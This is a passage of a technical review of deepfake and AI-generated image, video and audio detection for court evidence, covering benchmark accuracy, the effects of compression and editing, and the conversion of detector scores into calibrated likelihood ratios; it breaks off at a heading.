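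*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) uses clips closer to a recorded statement, with one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The set has 271 genuine clips and 2,420 fakes from seven generators. Nine face detectors, all trained on *FaceForensics++*, had AUCs from 0.756 to 0.943 on Celeb-DF++, a recent collection of face forgeries, but from 0.440 to 0.697 on the new clips. DFD-FCG, the best detector on Celeb-DF++, fell to 0.498.

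The researchers also showed muted five-second clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The table compares the volunteers with two of the stronger detectors on six kinds of fake.

| Generator | Released | AUC of GenD-PE | AUC of PwTF-DVD | Fakes that people recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, from a still image | November 2025 | 0.648 | 0.419 | 46.0% |
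| Wan 2.6 | December 2025 | 0.883 | 0.716 | 75.2% |
| Veo 3.1 | January 2026 | 0.766 | 0.267 | 47.5% |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | January 2026 | 0.665 | 0.345 | 76.5% |
| Kling 3.0 | February 2026 | 0.710 | 0.604 | 58.5% |
| LTX 2.3, from a still image | March 2026 | 0.815 | 0.795 | 25.2% |

Across all seven generators, people recognised 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% for Celeb-DF++ and 69.8% for DeepSpeak v2. They judged about three-quarters of the genuine clips correctly in each collection. The volunteers also called 24.0% of the genuine clips fake, so their result for LTX 2.3 is what one would expect if its fakes showed no visible flaws. Both detectors did fairly well on the same clips, so they must have responded to traces that people cannot see. A judge finding a clip convincing therefore does not show that a detector was wrong to flag it.

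General video classifiers do no better. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), two of them had average AUCs of 0.525 and 0.561 on videos from a set of mostly commercial generators.

### Current image generators

Image detectors are also less accurate on newer generators than on older ones. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested detectors on 33 generators. B-Free, one of the strongest detectors, was 98.9% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator from 2022, but 72.1% accurate on GPT-Image-2 and 60.2% on GPT-Image-1.5.

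Detectors do even worse on pictures that have misled the public. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used news reports and fact-checks to collect 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, most of them attached to claims about events. They added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten image detectors averaged a balanced accuracy of 58.0%. PE-518, which had averaged 95.0% on eight other collections, reached 60.6%. Six multimodal models adapted for forensic work averaged 60.4%, and eight general-purpose ones 73.1%. The best was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which caught 60.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the genuine photographs.

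Part of general-purpose models' lead may come from background knowledge that would not help in a private dispute. One model correctly responded to a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire by stating that the sign had survived the wildfire, but no model has such knowledge about a dented car in a private driveway.

The systems failed most completely on small edits. Yu and colleagues had the original photograph for 20 of the edited images. On 17 of these pairs, most of the 24 systems accepted both versions. One pair came from a case reported by Dazhong News, in which somebody submitted a photograph as proof that a fire hazard was gone, but two parked vehicles had been edited out of it. For this pair, no system both accepted the original and flagged the edited version.

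Few studies name the commercial products they test. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared five named products with seven general-purpose models and 24 open detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 of them fake. The table shows the commercial products, the open detector with the highest AUC and two of the general-purpose models, all at a threshold of 0.5.

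| System | Type | AUC | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 0.979 | 98.7% | 3 of 21 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 0.923 | 35.4% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | Commercial | 0.900 | 30.4% | 0 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 0.890 | 83.5% | 2 of 21 |
| DRCT | Open | 0.866 | 35.4% | 2 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General-purpose | 0.791 | 35.4% | 0 of 21 |
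| Sightengine | Commercial | 0.702 | 25.3% | 0 of 21 |
| Gemini | General-purpose | 0.700 | 51.9% | 1 of 21 |

Commercial products did best in this test, as they did in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, but they differed widely. TruthScan and Hive separated fakes from genuine images well but missed about two-thirds of the fakes, because most fakes scored below the 0.5 cutoff. With only 21 genuine images, the test is far too small to establish a false-positive rate. A product that wrongly flags 13% of genuine images would have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors on 21 of them.

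Chandra and colleagues suggest that commercial detectors may do better mainly because they have better training data, since the open video and audio detectors they retrained performed nearly as well as the best commercial products. If so, a company keeps its advantage only as long as it keeps its data current.

### SLED-1400 and photographs of everyday disputes

None of these collections consists of pictures that people typically submit in civil claims. SLED-1400, the dataset Tan and colleagues used to study lay people and multimodal models, comes closer. It covers ten categories: product defects, spoiled food, environmental damage, receipts, delivery scenes, and damaged clothing, electronics, household goods, cars and plants. For each category, the researchers chose 20 authentic photographs from public collections and web searches, rejecting anything that looked staged or professionally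 lit. GPT-4o then described each photograph, and six generators each made a picture from the description, for a total of 200 authentic and 1,200 synthetic images.

The photographs resemble exhibits but did not come from case files. The dataset has no crime scenes, injuries or surveillance footage. Every fake is a completely synthetic image, so the dataset cannot show how well anyone would spot a crack added to a genuine photograph.

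The 136 participants classified 64.8% of the images correctly, excluding the 5.4% of answers that were "unsure". The generator made a large difference. The table shows the share of fakes that each group recognised. The last column shows the best of three purpose-built detectors, a vision model that its developers had fine-tuned to detect AI images.

| Generator | Lay people | Average of four multimodal models | Best purpose-built detector |
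|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 14.5% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 4.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% | 11.0% |
| All six | 65.4% | 44.1% | 9.2% |

The other two purpose-built detectors did even worse. CNNDetect caught 1.2% of the 1,200 fakes, and UniFD caught none. All three had high specificity, wrongly flagging at most 2.5% of the real photographs, but they missed nearly all the fakes. These are older public detectors, and the study did not test commercial ones.

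Among the four multimodal models, Gemini 3 Flash detected the most fakes (57.8%) and GPT-5.1 the fewest (32.2%). The models' confidence ratings were misleading. GPT-5.1, for example, was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence at five out of seven, but 29% of the time at seven. People judged their own reliability better, and their accuracy rose from about 30% at level two to 82% at level seven.

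Participants did poorly on receipts, rejecting about half of the real ones, and their explanations help explain why. Those who rejected real receipts pointed to creases, warping and uneven alignment, which are all normal on thermal paper after a week in a pocket. Tan and colleagues conclude that telling people to look for odd text would not help, since they already do. The participants had no legal or forensic training, and 98% of the written reasons were in Chinese, so judges or examiners elsewhere might do better or worse.

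### Recompression, resizing and screen recording

Ordinary handling of a file can hide the traces of a generator the detector was trained on, and it can add traces that make a genuine file look generated. In the *FaceForensics++* tests, heavy compression lowered the detectors' accuracy even on the kinds of forgeries they were trained on.

Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, separated the effect of processing from that of new generators by comparing clean images with processed copies. Each copy went through a random chain of one to five steps, drawn from 35 kinds of processing. On their hardest set, the AUC of the detector SPAI fell from 0.737 to 0.541, and that of DRCT from 0.656 to 0.535. No conventional detector scored above 0.550 on the processed images without further training.

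The type of error depended on the processing. JPEG compression, especially when repeated, mainly made conventional detectors miss fakes, while compression by a neural network mainly raised false positives. Repeated JPEG compression hurt performance even at the mildest setting, which is a concern for photographs sent through several messaging apps, since these apps commonly shrink and recompress images. A multimodal model in the comparison flagged more genuine images and missed fewer fakes under every kind of processing. Such models' perfect record on the clean photographs of SLED-1400 may therefore not hold for pictures shared in a chat group.

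Liang and colleagues simulated the whole process of sharing a video on social media. Five configurations of detectors built on multimodal models caught an average of 46.0% of the fakes in their original form, but only 1.4% after the simulated sharing.

A detector's own resizing also affects its error rate. Yu and colleagues trained two versions of one detector, one that scales each picture to 336 pixels square and one that scales it to 518. The 336-pixel version wrongly flagged 8.6% of genuine photographs and the 518-pixel version 1.7%, while both caught about the same share of fakes.

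A screen recording creates a new file by encoding the picture as drawn at the screen's resolution, often with menus and captions around it. The evidence on how recapture affects detection is less direct. The detector B-Free had a balanced accuracy of 97.0% on Synthbuster, a set of diffusion-model images, and 71.9% on RRDataset, which includes images photographed or captured from a screen. The two sets also differ in other ways, so recapture may explain only part of the gap.

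Cropping an image out of the surrounding post or collage helps some detectors and harms others. Among 126 such images found by Yu and colleagues, cropping raised the share of fakes that the detector AIDE caught from 11.9% to 34.9%. It lowered the average for general-purpose models by 12.8 percentage points, partly because it removed captions and visible watermarks that showed the images were fake. An examiner should run a detector on the earliest available copy and report any cropping or conversion.

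People can also deliberately alter a file to lower the score a detector gives it. Deshmukh and colleagues cite studies in which such alterations defeated detectors that performed well on untouched files. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites a benchmark in which simple changes in quality defeated most open detectors. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of authenticity when the person offering the file had a reason to disguise it.

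### Genuine footage that software has processed with AI

Many phones and editing programs now use AI to sharpen faces, reduce noise or remove passers-by. The owner of such a picture may honestly call it a photograph, while a detector may correctly find that a neural network produced some of its pixels. Whether that is a false positive depends on what the detector is being used to determine. Yu and colleagues instructed general-purpose models to treat AI enhancement as a reason to flag a picture. A court would more often want to know whether the enhancement changed anything relevant to the case.

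Some false alarms are likely, because a diffusion model's processing can leave a detectable trace in a photograph that nobody edited. Gushchin and colleagues found false positives after neural compression, which supports this expectation. But the false-alarm rate for ordinary phone footage is still largely unmeasured. *SSAFE* (2026) comes closest to measuring it, with a test set that includes photographs from recent smartphones. Its best detector correctly accepted 98.3% of all the genuine images, but this figure also covers pictures from stock-photo websites and does not isolate the effect of any phone feature.

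Detectors also often miss AI edits made on a phone. Deshmukh and colleagues, who counted such edits as fakes, describe pictures edited with Samsung's Galaxy AI as the hardest group in their test. Most of each picture is authentic, which pulls the score for the whole image towards "genuine". If a litigant uses a phone to erase a warning sign from a photo, a detector may therefore rate the photo as genuine. It could also rate a dark photo as fake when the litigant has only sharpened it.

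### Error rates for different groups of people

A detector trained mostly on some groups of people may make more errors on others, for the same reason that it fails on unfamiliar generators. An overall error rate can hide this. If one group appears in a tenth of the genuine videos in a test set, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of those videos but 3% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate is only 4.7%.

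Benchmarks of current generators seldom report errors by group. Chandra and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in results on images by skin colour. They caution that the detectors may have performed too poorly on everyone for a difference to show, so the result is weak evidence of equal treatment. But they found that retrained audio detectors were 7.2% less accurate on recordings in languages other than English.

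For a particular case, the useful figure is the detector's false-positive rate at the examiner's threshold on genuine recordings of people similar to the person shown. A few dozen such recordings could reveal a rate as high as 20%, but could not rule out a smaller difference.

### What the remedies gain

Developers can retrain a detector on newer fakes, train it on output from a wider range of generators, build it on a large pretrained model, or combine several detectors. Tests of each step should measure how much it improves results on generators released afterwards, since a forger can always use the latest one.

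In a rare direct test of retraining, Shykula and colleagues trained new versions of GenD-PE, their strongest detector, each on clips from a single newer generator instead of on *FaceForensics++*. The table shows the AUC of three versions on generators released after both new training generators.

| Test generator | Trained on *FaceForensics++* (2019) | Trained on Wan 2.2 (July 2025) | Trained on HunyuanVideo 1.5 (November 2025) |
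|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.6 (December 2025) | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.931 |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 (January 2026) | 0.665 | 0.885 | 0.968 |
| Veo 3.1 (January 2026) | 0.766 | 0.805 | 0.956 |
| Kling 3.0 (February 2026) | 0.710 | 0.506 | 0.699 |
| LTX 2.3, from text (March 2026) | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.824 |
| LTX 2.3, from a still image (March 2026) | 0.865 | 0.706 | 0.670 |
| Average | 0.781 | 0.764 | 0.841 |

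Training on HunyuanVideo made the detector very good at recognising clips from Grok and Veo, but it did not help with Kling and made the detector much worse on one kind of LTX clip. Training on Wan 2.2 slightly lowered the average. Newer training data can help a great deal, but nobody can predict which later generators it will help with. Tan and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Epstein and colleagues similarly found that retraining image detectors as new generators came out improved detection of future generators, but that a major change in generator design still reduced accuracy.

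Retraining can also make a detector worse at identifying older fakes. After further training on the *REALIS* images, RINE's AUC rose from 0.547 to 0.851 on the clean images of the hardest set but fell from 0.973 to 0.882 on GenImage. The best retrained detector reached an AUC of 0.752 on the processed images. Gains on future generators would be smaller, because some of the generators in the tests also supplied training images.

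Training on a wider range of generators generally helps, and variety seems to matter more than the number of images. In *SSAFE*, a detector trained on 288,000 images from two generation methods scored 72.7% on GPT-Image-1, while one trained on 10,000 carefully selected images from eight methods scored 94.2%. A third version, trained on 35 methods, scored 100% on GPT-Image-1 but only 70.4% on the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4. The best training set may therefore differ between a photograph from 2023 and one from 2026.

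Features from large pretrained models give detectors a better baseline. The strongest detectors in *Media Intelligence Platform* use them, as does GenD-PE, though transfer between datasets remained weak. PE-518 and UniFD also use them but did poorly on circulating images and on SLED-1400.

Combining detectors works only if they make different mistakes. All four multimodal models in the SLED-1400 study missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. If their errors had been independent, all four would have missed only about 9.9%. Errors by people and models overlapped less, but the majority of people and the majority of models were both wrong on 15.2% of the images. Yu and colleagues paired different types of detector and flagged an image if either one did. In 35 of 80 pairings of an image detector with a general-purpose model, balanced accuracy was higher than with the general-purpose model alone. In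 the others, the extra false positives offset or outweighed the extra fakes caught.

Vendors update commercial detectors frequently, so the version that scored a file in March may no longer exist when the case comes to trial in November, and its replacement may score the same file differently. The examiner therefore needs to record the version used. The opposing party needs access to that version, or at least to tests of it on generators that were available when the disputed file could have been made.

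## From a detector's score to its weight as evidence

Many detectors report a percentage. *86% fake* (Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon, 2026) gives the example "86% likelihood that this video is a deepfake". This percentage does not reflect the other evidence in the case, and its meaning depends on the files that the developer used to train and test the detector. A juror who hears it will probably conclude that there is a 14% chance the video is genuine. For these reasons, that would be a mistake even if the detector were excellent.

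### What the percentage leaves out

A neural network learns how common fakes are in its training files as well as what they look like. The ASVspoof 5 training set, for example, has 163,560 fake clips and 18,797 genuine ones, so about 90% are fake. A network that had learned nothing about speech could do best in training by giving every clip a 0.90 probability of being fake. Some developers correct for this imbalance, but a lawyer who sees only the score cannot tell whether they did.

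Even a percentage that someone has checked holds only for the mix of genuine and fake files used in the check. Suppose half of the test files were fake, and 86% of the files that scored about 0.86 turned out to be fake. Fakes were about six times as common as genuine files at that score (0.86 / 0.14 = 6.1). If only one file in 100 had been fake, a file with the same score from the same detector would have had a 5.8% probability of being fake.

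Zotovic and colleagues also object that such percentages don't account for other explanations, such as compression or natural irregularities in lighting and movement. An examiner can address both problems by asking how often the detector gives this result for genuine files and how often for fakes.

### Likelihood ratios and priors

The likelihood ratio compares the two frequencies:

LR = P(result given fake) / P(result given genuine)

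A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the item is fake, a ratio below 1 supports the claim that it is genuine, and a ratio of 1 supports neither. To find out how far a result should change someone's mind, multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR

The odds are the probability that the item is fake divided by the probability that it is genuine. The prior odds are the odds before considering the detector's result, and the posterior odds are the odds after.

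If a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine files, it is nine times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine file, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. When the detector passes a file, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.90, or one ninth.

| Probability of a fake before the test | After the detector flags the file | After the detector passes the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
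| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 50% |

The first row can be checked by counting. Of 10,000 files, 100 are fake, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 genuine files, so only 90 of the 1,080 flagged files (8.3%) are fake. An expert who tells a jury that this detector is "90% accurate" is correct, but jurors may take this to mean that a flagged file has a 90% probability of being fake. That follows only if they thought, before learning the detector's result, that the file was as likely to be fake as genuine.

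A likelihood ratio measures only how strongly the evidence supports one stated proposition over another. Voice comparison addresses only who is speaking, so a cloned voice can receive a high ratio for "same speaker". In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, a practising examiner in the Czech Republic obtained ratios between 3.1 and 388 for four genuine recordings, and ratios of 32.7 and 14.9 for two clones made with ElevenLabs. The examiner did not mention possible synthesis in the conclusions for either clone, despite an instruction to consider it.

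### Who sets the prior

In a trial, the prior is up to whoever decides the facts, either the jury or a judge sitting alone. It depends on evidence such as whether the person who supplied the recording had a reason to forge it and whether phone records show the call. The examiner usually has not heard that evidence and has no special skill in weighing it. If the examiner factored the phone records into a percentage and the jury then considered them again, they would count twice.

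*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same division of work, in which the examiner supplies the likelihood ratio, and the court supplies the prior and decides how serious each kind of error would be. If a court thought it ten times worse to reject a genuine recording than to accept a fake, and considered genuine and fake equally probable before seeing the detector's result, it would need a ratio above 10 to treat the recording as fake. The ratio for the detector in the table is slightly too low.

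Jurors do not have to put a number on their prior, and few would want to. An expert can still show them how the same result would change several different priors, as the table does, without recommending one. Even if the share of all court exhibits that are fake were known, it would not determine the prior for a particular exhibit, because the parties will have produced evidence about that exhibit.

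### Turning a continuous score into a ratio

A verdict of "fake" discards information, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as fake at the usual threshold. Examiners can instead calculate a likelihood ratio for the score. *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* (2014) describes how this works in speaker recognition. The examiner runs the same software on labelled samples similar to those in the case, and treats the score in the case as the evidence to be explained. This step is called calibration. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) reports that no authorship attribution method yet produces well-calibrated ratios without it.

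The simplest way to calculate the ratio is to count files. If 30 of 1,000 fakes and 20 of 1,000 genuine files score between 0.85 and 0.87, a score of 0.86 has a ratio of 1.5. But few laboratories have enough files to fill every narrow band of scores, so examiners usually fit a smooth curve to each group's scores and take the ratio of the two curves' heights at the score in question.

Negroni and colleagues tried two ways of fitting the curves. One follows the data closely, but it can produce a lower ratio for a higher score where the data happen to be uneven. The other assumes that each group's scores form a bell curve and that both curves have the same width. The natural logarithm of the ratio is then a straight-line function of the score s:

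log LR = a × s + b

where a = (μ_f − μ_g) / σ² and b = −a × (μ_f + μ_g) / 2. Here μ_f is the average score of the fakes, μ_g is the average score of the genuine files, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures the width of the curves.

Scores between 0 and 1 do not form bell curves, so the examiner first stretches the scale by replacing each score p with log(p / (1 − p)). A score of 0.86 becomes 1.82. The table applies the formula to two invented sets of test files.

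| Test files | Average of the genuine files | Average of the fakes | Standard deviation | Ratio for a score of 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | −3 | 3 | 1.5 | 127 |
| Recordings sent through a messaging app | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In this example, the app's compression raises the detector's scores for genuine recordings, so a score of 0.86 is good evidence that an original recording is fake but almost no evidence that a forwarded one is.

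The straight line becomes unreliable at extreme scores. For the original recordings, it would convert a score of 0.999 into a ratio of about 100 million. A test on a few hundred files cannot support a ratio that high, so an examiner should cap it at what the number of test files can justify.

### Testing the conversion with Cllr

Someone then has to check the ratios on labelled files that played no part in the calibration. The standard measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which penalises ratios that point the wrong way. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) gives the formula for authorship. For deepfakes it becomes

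Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over the fakes + average of log₂(1 + LR) over the genuine files]

A lower Cllr is better. A perfect system would score 0, and one that gave every file a likelihood ratio of 1 would score 1, so a system with a Cllr above 1 is worse than no system at all.

The penalty for an error grows with the confidence of the error. A genuine file with a ratio of 9 adds 3.3 to the sum for genuine files, while a fake with the same ratio adds 0.15 to the sum for fakes. Each sum is then divided by the number of files in its group. The detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine files has a Cllr of 0.47 if its user reports ratios of 9 and 1/9. If the user exaggerates and reports 999 and 1/999, the Cllr rises to 1.00. The error rates are the same in both cases, so neither accuracy nor the equal error rate (EER) would reveal the exaggeration.

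Examiners can also measure how much of the cost comes from poor calibration. They recalculate Cllr after adjusting the ratios to be perfectly calibrated for the test files, as *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) explains. The remaining cost comes from the system's inability to tell the groups apart, and the difference between the two figures is the calibration loss. In the example, exaggeration accounts for 0.53 of the 1.00. Good calibration is not enough, because a system that gives every file a ratio of 1 is perfectly calibrated but useless. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) warns against judging a system by either part alone.

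Most of the evidence comes from speech detectors, because the organisers of ASVspoof 5 reported Cllr as well as the EER. In *WeDefense*, Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues (2026) measured one detector before and after calibration. Negroni and colleagues combined five small detectors, each looking for a single flaw in synthetic speech, such as a pitch that jumps or sound that is too smooth. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's product.

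| System | Test data | EER | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | ASVspoof 5 | 0.14% | 0.015 |
| Third-placed entry, outside data allowed | ASVspoof 5 | 3.42% | 0.19 |
| Detector in *WeDefense*, calibrated | ASVspoof 5 | 8.08% | 0.56 |
| Five single-flaw detectors combined | ASVspoof 2019 | 19.76% | 0.64 |
| Winning entry, outside data allowed | ASVspoof 5 | 2.59% | 0.79 |
| Detector in *WeDefense*, uncalibrated | ASVspoof 5 | 8.08% | 1.28 |
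| AASIST, supplied for comparison | ASVspoof 5 | 29.12% | 4.00 |

The winning entry separated fake from genuine speech better than the third-placed one, but its Cllr was about four times as high. Its developers had mapped the scores to a range from 0 to 1 without calibrating them. Wang and colleagues explain that anyone who read those scores as log-likelihood ratios and applied the challenge's threshold would have accepted every fake as genuine. A court should not assume that the most accurate detector gives the most trustworthy scores.

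Very low Cllr values are possible in forensic science. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) reports a Cllr of 0.0225 for a neural network that compares glass samples. ARCAS achieved an even lower value on ASVspoof 5, but that result may not hold because deepfake generators, unlike glass, change from month to month.

### Validation that resembles the case

A calibration can fail when the files differ from those used to calibrate the detector. Zhang and colleagues calibrated their detector on the ASVspoof 5 development data, where its Cllr was 0.076. On the final test, which used other kinds of attack, its Cllr was 0.564. Negroni and colleagues tried four kinds of calibration data for their five detectors, and only one kind brought the Cllr below 1. That set pooled real attacks from ASVspoof 2019, which also supplied the test recordings. Adding more recordings to this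 set made almost no difference, and the best result came with only 50 recordings of each attack.

With the same calibration but speech collected in ordinary conditions, one of the five detectors, which checks for over-smoothed sound, gave genuine recordings a higher average log-ratio (0.31) than fakes (0.24). An expert relying on it would have been slightly more inclined to suspect the genuine recordings than the fakes.

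The tests of ARCAS show how much this can matter. The company used one version of the product and one threshold throughout. The table converts the product's error rates into likelihood ratios.

| Test recordings | Fakes caught | Genuine recordings flagged | Ratio when it flags a recording | Ratio when it passes a recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 (English audiobooks) | 99.94% | 0.16% | about 630 | about 1/1,800 |
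| HQ-MPSD, English | 93.0% | 0.4% | about 230 | about 1/14 |
| ML-ITW (social media, 14 languages) | 78.8% | 4.3% | about 19 | about 1/5 |
| HQ-MPSD, Polish | 91.8% | 22.3% | about 4 | about 1/9 |

The English and Polish recordings in HQ-MPSD, a collection that mixes wholly and partly fake clips, come from similar audiobooks. Yet a detector's flag on an English recording is evidence of fakery more than 50 times as strong as a flag on a Polish one. Selvarajan and colleagues advise customers who handle Polish speech to check the false-alarm rate on local recordings first.

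A low score can mislead just as badly. In another collection, LlamaPartialSpoof, ARCAS flagged only 4% of clips in which less than a tenth of the sound was fake. If the dispute is about one altered phrase, the detector's failure to flag the recording has a likelihood ratio of about 0.96, which is almost no evidence of authenticity. Half of the fakes it missed in that collection scored 0.04 or less, so a reader who took the score as the probability that a clip was fake would have been wrongly confident that those clips were authentic.

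*Same Speaker, Not Human* recommends that a laboratory establish, before using a detector, whether the disputed recording falls within the conditions for which the detector has been validated. These include the language, recording channel, compression, later processing, length and background noise. If the recording falls outside them, the laboratory should collect genuine recordings and make fakes under conditions similar to those of the disputed recording, then test and calibrate the detector on both. For a voicemail, this could mean recording volunteers over the same phone network and sending clones of their voices through it. If the allegation concerns only a few words, the laboratory also has to test the detector on short segments.

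Estimating how often a detector flags genuine recordings is fairly straightforward, but estimating how often it flags fakes requires a guess about how a forger would have made the recording. The likelihood ratio depends on that guess. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of genuine files and catches 99% of one generator's output but 20% of another's, a flag has a ratio of 9.9 for the first generator and 2 for the second. When nobody knows which generator a forger would have used, the examiner should report the range of ratios instead of an average, and say which generators the tests covered.

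### What a test without errors can show

Vendors sometimes report that a detector made no false positives. The formula would then divide by zero and give an infinite ratio, which no finite test can justify.

Suppose a detector makes no errors on 300 genuine files. If its true error rate on such files were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of files gives approximately the same limit. If the detector also catches 90% of fakes, the examiner can defend a likelihood ratio of about 90 (0.90 / 0.01), but not the infinite ratio obtained by treating the error rate as zero. To defend a ratio of 9,000, the laboratory would need to test about 30,000 genuine files without an error.

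Small tests give a verdict little weight as evidence, even when they produce no false positives. In the listening part of the Czech study, one examiner labelled all 16 sentences from the ElevenLabs clones synthetic, but also 11 of the 16 genuine sentences. That examiner's verdict of "synthetic" therefore has a ratio of 16/11, or about 1.5. The other examiner labelled four of the 16 fakes synthetic and none of the genuine sentences. But with only 16 genuine sentences, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 17%, so the ratio the test can support is also only about 1.5 (0.25 / 0.17).

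Even those figures are too favorable, because the 16 sentences came from only four people. Errors tend to cluster by speaker and recording, so 300 clips cut from the speech of ten people provide less evidence than 300 independent trials would.

More importantly, the limit applies only to files like those tested. ARCAS flagged none of the 10,573 genuine recordings in LlamaPartialSpoof, which puts its false-positive rate there below 0.03%. For genuine Polish speech the rate was 22.3%, almost 800 times that limit. The statistics were sound in both cases, but the first figure would be no use for assessing a disputed recording of a defendant speaking Polish.

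### Combining detectors

An expert may run a second detector to confirm the first. The two likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the detectors make their errors independently given the truth. Among genuine files, a false alarm from the first must not make a false alarm from the second any more likely, and the same must hold for hits among fakes. If each detector flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine files, each has a ratio of 9. With independent errors, both will flag 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of fakes and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of genuine files, so the combined ratio is 0.81 / 0.01 = 81.

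If the second detector is a copy of the first under another name, it flags the same files. Together they flag 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine files, so the likelihood ratio is still 9. With a prior of 1%, a ratio of 9 raises the probability of a fake to 8.3%, while the ratio of 81 from two independent detectors would raise it to 45%. Most real pairs fall somewhere between. For example, if two detectors agree in flagging 81% of fakes and 5% of genuine files, the ratio is about 16.

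Detectors often share training data, and Zhang and colleagues found that combining two detectors trained on the same data could bring little or no benefit. The better detector alone had an equal error rate (EER) of 8.1%. Averaging the two detectors' scores gave 8.0%, and a more elaborate combination gave 8.4%.

Negroni and colleagues added up the log-ratios of their five detectors, which assumes that the detectors' results are independent. This worked better than taking the strongest single result, but it depends on each detector measuring something relevant. To demonstrate the danger of including one that doesn't, they added a sixth detector that measured only the length of silences. It cut the equal error rate from about 20% to about 12% by exploiting a known quirk of the test collection.

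The laboratory can run both detectors on the same labelled files, count how often each combination of results occurs, and calculate one likelihood ratio for the pair. The examiner then does not need to assume that the detectors' results are independent.

### Abductive corroboration

In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) suggests treating an image as synthetic only when several detectors flag it. This is abductive reasoning, which means looking for the explanation that best fits several pieces of evidence. Ali compares the idea to Scotland's rule that crucial facts in a criminal case need support from a second independent source.

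Ali tested three public detectors on 2,000 images generated by GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. The last column of the table is calculated from the counts.

| Result | Generated images (of 2,000) | Genuine photographs (of 2,000) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A flags the image | 1,701 | 336 | 5.1 |
| Detector B flags the image | 1,582 | 110 | 14.4 |
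| Detector C flags the image | 150 | 1 | 150, but very uncertain |
| At least two flag it | 1,389 | 33 | 42 |
| All three flag it | 130 | 0 | at least about 43 |

Requiring two detectors to flag a photograph cut the false-positive rate from 5.5% for detector B alone to 1.7%, although it also missed more of the fakes. But A and B did not make their errors independently. If they had, both would have flagged about 18 of the genuine photographs (336 × 110 / 2,000). They must both have flagged at least 32 of the 33 genuine photographs with two flags, because C flagged only one genuine photograph in total. An excess that large is very unlikely to be chance.

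Multiplying the ratios for A and B gives 73, but the measured ratio is about 42, so an expert who multiplied them would overstate the evidence by more than 70%. The two detectors overlapped on fakes about as much as independent detectors would, so shared false alarms account for almost all of the difference. One likely cause is that both detectors are built on the same pretrained image model, SigLIP2.

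Ali measured how similar the detectors were, but only by comparing which generated images they caught. A court worried about mistaking a genuine photograph for a fake needs a comparison of which genuine photographs the detectors wrongly flag.

Requiring several methods to agree has also not been shown to work better than using one good detector. On a subset of 400 images, Ali added the commercial detector Hive and a check for OpenAI's watermark. Requiring any two of the five methods to agree caught 91.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged four of 200 genuine photographs. Hive alone caught 84% of the fakes and wrongly flagged no genuine photographs. Requiring three methods to agree also eliminated the false positives, but caught only 69% of the fakes. Ali acknowledges that the study did not compare agreement with setting a stricter threshold for one detector.

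The ratio of 42 applies only to this test and should not be used in court. All the fakes came from one generator and had passed through the social network X, while all the genuine photographs came from another website and an older generation of cameras. These differences may partly explain why the detectors agreed. The method is still sound if an examiner measures the detectors' joint error rates on suitable files. Agreement between unrelated kinds of evidence, such as a detector's score and the phone company's records, is usually worth more than agreement between two networks, because file compression that distorts the score cannot also distort the records.

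### Wording the conclusion

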